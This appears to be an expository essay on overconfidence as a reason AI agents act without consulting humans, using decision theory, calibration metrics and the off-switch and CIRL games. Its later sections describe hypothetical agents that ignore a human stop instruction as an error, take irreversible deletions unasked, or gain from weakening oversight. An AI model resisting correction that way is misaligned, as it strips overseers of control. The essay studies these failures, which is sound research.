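# Overconfidence and miscalibration as a reason AI agents fail to ask humans when they should

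## Asking rules, confidence and calibration

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a file system, a browser or a company database. It carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. When it reaches a step where a human could tell it something useful, it must either go ahead or stop and ask. Many designs leave that choice to the agent, which acts when its confidence is high and asks when it is low. An agent with inflated confidence would then go ahead when it should ask, so overconfidence is a plausible cause whenever an agent fails to consult anyone.

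Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old files in a project folder. The folder holds an invoice template from 2019 that the office opens every week, and some video drafts from this spring that nobody has opened since. The agent should delete the template if "old" means created long ago, but the drafts if it means not opened lately. The request doesn't make clear which one the user meant. The task is therefore underspecified, which means nobody can do it correctly without information the agent lacks.

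The agent can act by picking one reading of the request and running the command, for example by deleting every file created before 2024. Or it can ask whether the user means files created long ago or files not opened lately, and delete nothing until the answer arrives. Asking interrupts the user's other work, and if the user is at lunch, it delays the job by an hour. The agent should weigh this against the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after hearing an answer instead of deciding now, before subtracting the burden of the interruption and delay. That value is large if the folder has no backup and smaller if deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a month. It is zero if both readings pick out the same files, because then no answer would change what the agent does.

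An agent misses a question when asking was worth the trouble and it did not ask. Whether asking was worth the trouble depends on the risks at the time of the decision, not on the outcome. An agent that correctly guesses creation date has still missed a question if it ran a fair risk of permanently destroying the template. An agent that deletes the wrong files has not missed a question if a misreading was very unlikely and the files were easy to restore.

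An agent's asking rule determines whether it acts at once or asks a human first. Commonly, the agent scores its next action between 0 and 1 and asks when the score falls below a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers. Under Chow's rule, a classifier withholds its label when the probability of its best guess is below a threshold set by the penalty for withholding.

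The agent in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) follows a different rule. It asks only when it expects a question to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the tool use that follows, which comes close to computing the value of information directly. In commercial products, the rule may be only a trained habit. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and supplies prompt wording for developers who want fewer questions. The guide doesn't mention a threshold. It is unknown whether such a model uses anything like one internally, and the argument that overconfidence keeps it from asking depends on whether it does.

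### Where the number comes from

The number that an agent uses as its probability of being right is its confidence signal. Developers have three ways to get one.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it did write gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of T tokens, developers often take the T-th root so that long answers don't look doubtful just because they are long. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant that shows the model its own proposed answer and uses the probability it assigns to that answer being true. Computing the signal takes about one run of the model. A known flaw of token probabilities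 is that the model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which lowers the probability of each.

The larger problem is access to token probabilities. OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings that return them from any request with reasoning switched on, and GPT-6 Astra does not run with reasoning off, though some smaller models, such as GPT-6 Luna, do. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software but ignores requests for token probabilities. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirmed that the Gemini 3 models deliberately no longer return them. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines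 can read all the token probabilities.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples needs no special access. The developer sends the same request, for example, ten times and counts how often the most common answer comes back; eight out of ten gives a confidence of 0.8. This takes ten runs instead of one, and an agent that takes fifty steps would need five hundred runs instead of fifty. Anthropic's layer returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. With reasoning on, OpenAI's models also don't accept the temperature setting, which would otherwise let a developer control how much the samples vary. Agreement is also harder to count for actions than for answers. Lin and colleagues point out that two differently written database queries can fetch the same records, and two identical calls to a changing service can return different results. In the file case, if all ten samples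 sorted by creation date, they would agree perfectly but give no information about what the user meant.

The third source is a stated percentage, which the developer gets by having the model write down how sure it is. This works through any interface and adds a line or two to the output. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that the figure shifts with the wording of the prompt, and Lin and colleagues report that models favour high, round numbers. Asking for the percentage may also draw effort away from the task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) ran five models on shopping, household and website tasks, and average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the prompts asked for more self-assessment. Each figure comes from about 2,500 runs, so a difference that small could be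 due to chance.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. A finding of overconfidence in one confidence signal therefore needs further evidence before it can be applied to another.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal has good calibration when it matches results: of all the cases with 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. Overconfidence is miscalibration in which confidence exceeds the actual rate of success. To put a figure on miscalibration, researchers sort cases into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

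$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, $N$ is the number of cases in all, and acc and conf are the share of right answers and the average confidence in the bin. An ECE of 0 is perfect. For the stated confidence of GPT-5.1, Matsnev measured values between 0.24 and 0.66 depending on the task and the prompt, always on the side of too much confidence. Those figures set the agent's confidence in its last action against the success of the whole task, so some of the gap may come from asking about one thing and marking another. The formula also throws away the sign of each gap, so an ECE alone does not reveal whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and its value moves with the choice of bins.

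Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten invented clean-up jobs, seven of which the agent gets right, show how much calibration and discrimination can differ.

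| Job | Outcome if the agent acts | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 98% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 97% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 96% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 96% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 91% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 90% |

Signal A is 70% for every job, and seven of the ten jobs succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because it is the same for every job, it is useless for choosing which ones to ask about, and its AUROC is 0.5. Signal B is higher for every successful job than for any failed one, so its AUROC is 1. However, it averages 95% while the success rate is 70%, which gives an ECE of 0.25 if all ten jobs share a bin.

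If the rule is to ask whenever confidence is below 80%, an agent using signal A asks ten times, seven of them needlessly. With B it never asks, and three folders lose the wrong files. Each of those three is a high-confidence error, a wrong answer whose confidence is above a stated cut-off, so a threshold rule lets it through. Anyone who has seen the outcomes can easily fix this by raising the threshold to 93%, so that the agent asks about exactly the three jobs that would have gone wrong. No threshold does that for A. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, rewards both properties but can still mislead. Lower is better, and A scores 0.21 to B's 0.25, though a developer would rather have B.

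High-confidence errors alone do not prove overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated agent that acts when it is 95% confident will be wrong one time in twenty, and if its threshold for asking was sensible, it was right not to ask in those cases. Distinguishing bad luck from overconfidence requires the success rate over many such cases, which developers seldom publish. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures in any of the reports.

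### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

The agent in the file case can be unsure whether its action will work. It may lack permission to delete, the command may fail on file names that contain spaces, or the creation dates may have changed when somebody moved the server. It can often settle these doubts without asking anyone, by reading the documentation or doing a dry run that lists the files without deleting them. The agent can also be unsure what the user wants, such as which files count as "old". An earlier message may contain a clue, and OpenAI describes Astra as filling routine gaps from context in this way, but the user remains the authority on whether the guess is right. Lin and colleagues match the response to the kind of doubt, pairing an ambiguous request with clarification and a missing fact with a look-up or a hand-over to someone who knows more.

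A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong when one number has to cover both. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of carrying out either reading correctly, and the chance that the user means creation date is 60%. If it deletes by creation date, the user gets the intended result with probability 0.6 × 0.99, about 59%. A signal that covers only the action stands at 99%, and a threshold rule lets the deletion go ahead. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the general form, in which the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is an average over the tasks $t$ that the user might have in mind:

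$$P(y \mid x) = \int_{t} P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)\,dt$$

More training can sharpen $P(y \mid t)$, the agent's skill at each task, but they argue that it cannot remove the uncertainty that arises when the user leaves something out. In their example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has no single answer until someone names a country. They cite a count that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a large set of Google queries.

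Matsnev argues that a single confidence score is not enough to decide when to ask. A low score could mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear, and an agent that has settled on an arbitrary reading will score high, so nobody notices the failure. Matsnev's agents therefore record two numbers at every step. The first is confidence that the action will help complete the task as the agent understands it. The second is request uncertainty, which is 0 when the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 when at least one detail is open, and 1 when critical details are missing. The agent asks a question whenever request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, regardless of its confidence.

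Statisticians have an older distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing would reduce. It fits agents badly, because the same doubt can be either kind. An agent unsure what "old" means in a request can't resolve the doubt from the request alone, but can resolve it by asking the user one question. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore conclude that the label depends on who is doing the modelling. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense keep the older terms and recommend abstaining when the input is ambiguous. That suits a model taking a test, but an agent with a user available does better to ask, within limits, since the user may not know the missing detail either and may lose interest after several questions.

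Measuring request uncertainty and action confidence separately helps only if the agent notices that the request is ambiguous. If an agent takes "old" to mean created long ago and never considers the other reading, its request uncertainty is 0 and its action confidence is 99%, so it deletes the template and keeps the drafts without asking. This is an unknown unknown, an error that the confidence signal gives no warning of, often because the agent never considered the possibility.

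### The claim in three links

A model's confidence depends partly on its training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it to imitate good responses to requests. Preference fine-tuning trains it on judgements of which of two answers is better, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method that needs less compute. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can verify, such as a sum or code with tests. Two handbooks, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *What Broke & Why* (2026), present the stages in this order. Many researchers suspect that the later stages push confidence above accuracy.

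The claim to test is that agents miss questions because they are overconfident. It has three links, which need different evidence.

The first link is that the agent's confidence is too high. Calibration measurements are direct evidence on this if they use the same signal the asking rule uses.

The second is that confidence is too high on the inputs that matter, where an answer would change the action and a mistake would do more harm than a question. An average can hide this. Suppose an agent has 90% confidence on each of a hundred requests, and gets 79 of the 80 clear ones right but only 11 of the 20 ambiguous ones. Its overall accuracy matches its confidence exactly, but its accuracy on the ambiguous requests is only 55%. A model can also show the opposite pattern, with confidence that is far too high on trivia but appropriately low on vague instructions.

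The third link is that excess confidence causes the agent not to ask. An agent might recognise that "old" has two meanings, and even write this in its reasoning, but delete the files anyway because its training rewarded finishing tasks or because it was instructed to get on with the job. Better calibration would not make that agent ask. OpenAI's suggested prompts for reducing questions similarly tell the model to lean towards action, without giving it any information about what the user wants. Matsnev's design builds in the third link by requiring the agent to ask when the score is 0.5 or more. In an agent without such a rule, only an experiment that changes confidence and holds everything else fixed can establish the link.

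## What decision theory predicts for an overconfident agent

Decision theory gives a standard for when an agent ought to ask, and a way to work out what it loses when its confidence is too high. Suppose the agent in the file case has settled on the likelier reading of "old" and is ready to delete. A question costs the user c, and deleting the wrong files costs L, both in minutes of work. Suppose also that the user answers correctly and that the agent then does exactly what the user wants. If the agent's reading is right with probability p, acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c whatever the answer turns out to be. So the agent should ask when

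$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

If asking a question takes one minute and a wrong deletion wastes ten, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%. The threshold rises to 99% if a wrong deletion wastes a hundred minutes and to 99.9% if it wastes a thousand. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) assigns a utility to every combination of decision and outcome. For these examples, its threshold for choosing between two options reduces to 1 − c/L, where c is the time a question takes and L is the time a wrong deletion wastes.

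The threshold holds only if the answer settles the matter and the agent has no third option. Otherwise the agent has to compute the value of information itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it out for a language-model agent. Let b be the agent's belief about what the user might want, θ one such possibility, and U(θ, a) the utility of action a if θ is true. The best expected utility now is

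$$V(b)=\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

A question q may bring various answers y, each of which would change the belief to b_y. The value of information is the average of the best expected utilities after each answer, minus the best expected utility now:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_{y} P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

The agent asks the best available question if its value exceeds c. The earlier threshold follows if the right deletion has utility 0 and the wrong one has utility −L. The best expected utility is then −(1 − p)L before asking and 0 after any answer, because the agent then knows which files to delete. The value of the question is the difference, (1 − p)L, so the agent asks if (1 − p)L exceeds c, as before.

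When the agent has a third option, it may have no reason to ask even if it is very unsure. Suppose it can move the invoice template and the video drafts to an archive folder, and the user would need half a minute to sort them out later under either reading. Archiving guarantees the agent a score of at least −0.5, so no answer is worth more than half a minute. The agent should not ask a question that takes a minute of the user's time, even if it thinks the two readings are equally likely. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) derive the threshold rule as a special case in which only one probability varies.

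In 1967 I. J. Good proved that the value of information, before costs, is never negative. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that the proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of conditional probability, and can learn at no cost. Neth also concedes that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to such a decision rule, so the theorem may not describe a language model. Even an ideal agent has to use its own probabilities. If its confidence q that it is right is higher than the true probability p, it values asking at (1 − q)L, where L is the loss from acting wrongly, when the correct value is (1 − p)L. It can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still fail to ask when it should.

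### The price of overconfidence

How much harm overconfidence does depends on how the agent's confidence differs from the true probability of success. A convenient model for calculation multiplies the true log-odds by a constant k to get the agent's log-odds. If the probability of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. At k = 1 the agent is calibrated. At k = 2 it squares the odds, so true odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 and a true 75% becomes 90%.

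The agent acts without asking once its own odds reach L/c − 1, and by then the true odds have reached only the k-th root of that figure. The largest expected loss it accepts in silence is therefore

$$\frac{L}{1+(L/c-1)^{1/k}}\;\approx\; c^{1/k}\,L^{\,1-1/k}.$$

For a calibrated agent, the expression on the left equals c exactly, because the threshold was chosen to make them equal. With k = 2 and c = 1, the expression grows roughly as the square root of L.

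| Cost of a wrong action (L) | Threshold for asking | True success rate when the agent reaches it | Largest expected loss accepted in silence | The same for a calibrated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 75% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 90.9% | 9.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 96.9% | 30.7 | 1 |

These figures are an illustration, and the factor of 2 is invented. A real model may stretch its odds more on some tasks than on others, or distort them in some other way.

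In the illustration, when a wrong action carries a loss of 100, the agent misses questions only if its true chance of success is between 90.9% and 99%. Above that range it is right not to ask, and below it the agent asks as it should. Stretching the log-odds leaves 50% at 50%, because even odds stay even when squared. So if two readings are equally likely and a mistake would carry a large loss, this kind of overconfidence can't explain why an agent didn't ask. Either its confidence is wrong in some cruder way, for instance because it never thought of the second reading, or something other than confidence kept it from asking.

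One might object that a rule sensitive to stakes already takes care of the danger, since it makes the agent ask more when more is at risk. It does, and the protection is considerable. Take L = 1,000 and compare the rule with a fixed threshold of 90%. A calibrated agent with the fixed threshold accepts expected losses of up to 100 without asking. An overconfident agent whose threshold rises to 99.9% accepts at most 31. Anyone forced to choose between the two should take the overconfident agent. (With both faults, the figure is 250.)

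But the rule does this by relying on confidence very close to 1, where calibration is hardest to check. To be 95% sure that an agent's error rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 independent cases with no errors. An error rate below 1% requires 299 such cases, and one below 0.1% requires 2,995. The agent must have been confident enough to act in all of them, and they should preferably come from tasks with similar stakes. A developer is likely to have few records of such tasks and strong reasons not to collect more by letting the agent try them. The agents that Dong and colleagues built keep asking for longer when a correct answer is worth more, but the models' beliefs were less well calibrated on medical diagnosis, the high-stakes task, than on guessing animals.

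### Doubt about what the human wants

The same reasoning appears in a model that researchers designed for a more dramatic problem, whether a robot would let a human switch it off. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot has a plan whose utility to a human is U. The robot wants what is best for the human but doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan, do nothing, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human lets the plan go ahead when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

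$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is the value of information again, because the human's decision reveals whether U is above or below zero. The gain is zero if the robot is already certain which it is, and positive otherwise.

The gain from waiting also shrinks quickly as the robot becomes surer. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1. With a standard deviation of 1, it puts the chance that the plan is harmful at 16%, and the gain from waiting is about 0.083. Halving the standard deviation cuts that chance to 2.3% and the gain to about 0.004, roughly a twentieth of what it was. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, so even the smaller gain is reason enough to wait. But if a proposal lowers the human's utility by 0.01, a robot that wrongly holds the narrower belief acts without asking, even though the gain under the wider belief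 is about eight times that loss.

Neth works through an everyday version in which an assistant decides whether to book a hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's utility to its owner is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, the expected utility is 10 if it books at once and 18 if it asks first. If it thinks the range is −10 to 90, it is 90% sure that the owner wants the hotel, and asking first raises the expected utility only from 40 to 40.5. An assistant that holds the second belief when the first is correct would therefore not ask if asking reduced utility by 1, even though the answer would be worth 8.

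Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be of little use. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, so a designer can't solve the problem just by making the robot less certain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reproduce the central result for a robot that learns the human's preferences from noisy choices. They too find that the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent gains from weakening human oversight if it treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake, though he adds that it is disputed how common such agents are.

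All this assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where it isn't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a human's goal from the human's behaviour. In the example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, and prefers it in both cases. Nothing the human could reveal about θ would change its choice, so it places no value on information about θ. In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty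 and θ is 1, the human loses 50. These games lower the average by 2.5, which the other games can't make up because none yields more than 2. Giving the human a shutdown button doesn't help, since the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

Carey notes that a wrong prior, meaning a wrong belief before any evidence arrives, causes the same trouble. In a modified version of his example, the robot has the correct formula but starts with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 that θ is 1, and it assumes that humans give the wrong instruction one time in 200. When the human tells it to stop, its probability that θ is 1 rises to about 2%, and it still expects to gain about 1 by continuing, against 0 for stopping. It concludes that the human has probably made a mistake and carries on. With a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, it would have obeyed. Overconfidence can therefore lead an agent to see no point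 in asking, and to dismiss the answer as an error if it does ask. A starting probability of exactly zero is worse, because no answer can raise it.

Carey's preferred remedy is a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. In his example, hard-coding the robot to obey a stop instruction raises the achievable average from below zero to 0.9, provided that the robot can't find a way around the button. A developer can add a similar backstop to an asking rule by requiring the agent to ask before any permanent deletion, whatever its confidence. A calibrated agent then has to ask too, even in the many cases where it would have been right to act. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug and call it practically useless. When their version of the game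 penalizes questions, the best robot sometimes acts on an uncertain plan without asking. In a comment under the post, Gleave calls this desirable behaviour in an assistant so long as its uncertainty is calibrated.

### Which miscalibration a new threshold can repair

As with signal B in the clean-up jobs, a developer who knows how an overconfident agent errs can raise its threshold for acting. In the log-odds illustration with L = 100, the agent should act only if its true chance of success is at least 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. The agent squares the true odds, so the developer sets the threshold at 9,801 to 1, or about 99.99% confidence. The agent is as overconfident as before, but it now asks in exactly the cases where a calibrated agent would.

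Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this in general, using the calibration curve, which gives the actual success rate at each level of confidence. The best policy based on the confidence signal alone replaces each level with its actual success rate and then applies the ordinary threshold. If the curve never falls as confidence rises, moving the threshold on the raw signal produces the same decisions and leaves no loss due to miscalibration, however large the distortion. If the curve dips, so that the agent is right more often at 80% confidence than at 90%, no single threshold on the raw signal produces the same decisions, but the developer can still correct each level separately.

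Both repairs require records of confidence and outcome. The corrected threshold has to move by a different amount for each level of stakes. In the illustration, it goes from 90% to 98.8% when L is 10, and from 99.9% to 99.9999% when L is 1,000. A model that favours round percentages will never state a confidence of 99.9999%. It will state 99% or 100% for many cases whose real chances differ, so its stated confidence can't be used to rank those cases. Temperature scaling, a common method of recalibration, removes the need to correct each threshold separately. It divides the log-odds by a constant fitted to past cases. This fully corrects the invented distortion in the illustration, but it corrects a real distortion only to the extent that it has the same shape.

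Recalibration does not restore lost discrimination. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence for each of a hundred requests at L = 10. Eighty are clear, and it succeeds on 99% of them. Twenty are ambiguous, and it succeeds on 60%. The overall success rate is 91.2%, so recalibration lowers the agent's confidence to 91.2% for every request. That is still above the 90% threshold, so the agent acts on all of them, including the ambiguous ones.

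| Policy | Expected cost over the hundred requests |
|---|---|
| Act on everything | 88 |
| Ask about everything | 100 |
| Ask only about the twenty ambiguous requests | 28 |

No threshold reaches 28, because the confidence signal is the same for both groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use "grouping loss" to mean the spread of true probabilities behind a single confidence level, and they derive upper and lower bounds on how much it harms decisions. Reducing it takes new information about the cases, such as a separate score for how ambiguous the request is, or further training of the model. Lowering the agent's confidence on every request would not solve the problem either. If the agent reported 85% for everything, it would ask 100 times and take up 100 minutes of the user's time, which is worse than acting on everything.

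If an agent is overconfident by a similar amount on all requests, and its confidence still ranks them correctly by how likely it is to be right, a developer with a few thousand recorded outcomes can tune it to ask most of the questions it would otherwise miss. Tuning can't fix the problem if the agent is overconfident mainly on ambiguous requests.

### Fallible humans, partial answers and undoing mistakes

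The threshold 1 − c/L assumes that the human always answers correctly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any belief on the robot's side, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Benavoli and colleagues object that the model treats a human who makes mistakes as someone trying to minimise utility, which is an odd way to represent irrationality. The objection does not affect the arithmetic, because when there are only two options, making a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

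In the terms of the file case, suppose the user catches a share r of wrong deletions and mistakenly blocks a share f of right ones, and that a mistaken block costs G. Asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,rL \;-\; p\,fG \;>\; c.$$

With L = 100, r = 80%, f = 2%, G = 10 and c = 1, the threshold falls from 99% to 98.5%, so moderate human error only slightly weakens the case for asking. But above a confidence of 99.75%, the agent would decline to ask even if c were zero, because it expects the user to block more good than harm. The overconfident agent with k = 2 reaches that confidence when its true chance of success is only 95.2%. With that chance of success, handing the decision to the user is worth about 3.6 minutes before subtracting c.

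This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which is about learning. Neth distinguishes learning from handing over the decision, as the agent does here. An agent that is free to treat a human's mistaken "no" as evidence and overrule it can't expect to do worse by hearing it. But humans can then correct the agent only as far as its beliefs allow, which is Carey's problem again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes should not defer, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. An overconfident agent will treat too many adults like the toddler and fail to defer to them when it should.

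The human may also be perfectly rational but lack a fact that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with another file deletion example. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The agent has code that works on just one of the two, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

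| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks "shall I run it?", the user does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. So the agent does better by sometimes not asking, for a reason unrelated to overconfidence. But the problem is as much the question as the user. If the agent said which version the code was for, the user could approve it only when the versions matched, and the average would rise to 2. When a question omits information the human needs to answer it, its low value is weak evidence about whether the agent should have consulted anyone.

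Some answers resolve only part of the agent's uncertainty, and an agent that looks one question ahead can undervalue them. Suppose the agent is unsure of both the folder and the cut-off date, with two equally likely options for each. Deleting the right files is worth 1, deleting the wrong ones is worth -3, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent has a one in four chance of being right with no answers and a one in two chance with one answer, so in both cases it does nothing. Each question alone is therefore worth zero, but the two together are worth 1. Even a perfectly calibrated agent will never ask the first question if it applies the one-step formula. The full calculation that Tang and colleagues set out avoids this by counting what the agent can do later, including asking again, but it takes far more computation.

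Finally, the agent may be able to correct a mistake. If somebody notices a wrong deletion in time with probability d, and restoring the files then involves a loss of R, the expected loss from a mistake is dR + (1 − d)L instead of L. With L = 100 and R = 2, if the user notices nine times in ten, the expected loss is 11.8 and the threshold for asking drops from 99% to 91.5%. If somebody is certain to notice, the threshold drops to 50%. Acting first and fixing mistakes later is then often the better policy, and an agent that follows it has not failed to ask when it should have.

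The agent can also overestimate how likely the user is to notice. If the user notices only half the time, the expected cost is 51 and the threshold should be 98%. An agent that assumes the user notices nine times in ten will not ask when its confidence is between 91.5% and 98%, even if its confidence in the deletion is perfectly calibrated. A test that compares this confidence with the agent's success rate would not detect the error.

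## Errors that give the agent no warning

An agent deciding whether to ask can weigh only the possibilities it has thought of. In the file case, it compared two meanings of "old", but the user may have had a third in mind, such as "replaced by a newer version".

People call an error that comes without warning an unknown unknown, but the term has two senses. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost use it in *Beat the Machine* for a wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence. They contrast it with a known unknown, where the model's low confidence is a warning. The other sense is a possibility missing from the agent's set of hypotheses.

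An agent can underestimate the probability of a possibility or fail to consider it at all, and either error can occur without the other. If a request has three possible meanings, an agent that considers all three but gives the third a probability of 1% when it should be 20% can make a confident error. An agent that misses the third meaning may still be unsure which of the other two is right. It then asks because its confidence is low, and the user's reply may happen to reveal the meaning it missed. The agent doesn't ask if it has missed a meaning and the ones it did consider all lead to the same action.

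### Why a missing possibility makes a question look worthless

Suppose the folder holds contracts scanned in 2018 that nobody has opened since, along with several brochures from this month. The contracts are "old" under both of the agent's readings. But the user means the brochures that newer versions have replaced, and the contracts are still in force.

The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means creation date and a 40% chance that they mean the date last opened. Under both readings, deleting the contracts has utility 0 and any other deletion has utility −100. The agent would therefore delete the contracts whichever answer the user gave, so the expected utility is 0 with or without asking. Since the question would take a minute and add no expected utility, asking looks like a waste of time.

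The 60% and 40% made no difference to the result. To see why in general, let a* be an action that is best under every hypothesis θ to which the agent's belief b gives some probability. An answer y can move probability between these hypotheses, but can't add a new one, so a* is still best afterwards. Averaged over all possible answers, the updated beliefs equal the original belief. In the notation of the value-of-information formula,

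$$\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)=\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\sum_\theta b_y(\theta)\,U(\theta,a^*)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a^*)=V(b),$$

and the computed value of the question is zero. If there is really a 20% chance that the user means the replaced brochures, deleting the contracts carries an expected loss of 20 minutes, which a one-minute question would have avoided.

A designer could have the agent reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". With 5% reserved and a loss of 100 minutes, the expected loss from acting is 5 minutes, so the agent asks. The agent can't derive the 5% from the hypotheses it has, so the figure has to come from a record of how often users meant something it hadn't considered. If the reserve is the same for every request, the agent will ask about every request with these stakes, including the obvious ones. The wording of the question also matters,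 because "Which files do you mean?" lets the user give the third meaning, whereas "Created long ago, or not opened lately?" invites the user to pick one of two wrong answers.

### Calibration that holds only on average

Good average calibration can hide overconfidence on novel requests, as it can on ambiguous ones. Novel requests depend on something the agent has never had to consider. Suppose an agent is 95% confident on each of 1,000 requests. It gets 97.4% of the 950 routine ones right, but only half of the 50 novel ones. That makes about 950 successes, so its overall success rate matches its confidence.

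If a question takes one minute and a wrong action wastes ten, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 90%. It asks about none of the 1,000 requests. That is correct for the routine requests, where the expected loss from not asking is only about a quarter of a minute each. But the expected loss is five minutes for each of the 50 novel requests, so the agent should have asked about all of them. Asking would have taken 50 minutes and avoided an expected loss of 250.

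The match between the agent's average confidence and its success rate also depends on the mix of requests. If the same agent moves to an office where 20% of requests are novel, its success rate falls to 88% while its confidence stays at 95%. A developer who tested it in the first office would have had no reason to expect this gap.

Experiments with image classifiers support this pattern. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, first calibrated their classifiers by temperature scaling, so that ordinary overconfidence would not explain the results. They then measured how much they had to alter each image before the classifier changed its label. They found more errors than the classifiers' confidence implied among the images whose labels changed more easily than those of other images with similar confidence. Their score divides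 the number of errors found by the number expected. In the example above, a search that picked out exactly the 50 novel requests would find 25 errors where 95% confidence implies 2.5, a score of 10, even though the agent is perfectly calibrated overall.

### How researchers have searched for confident errors

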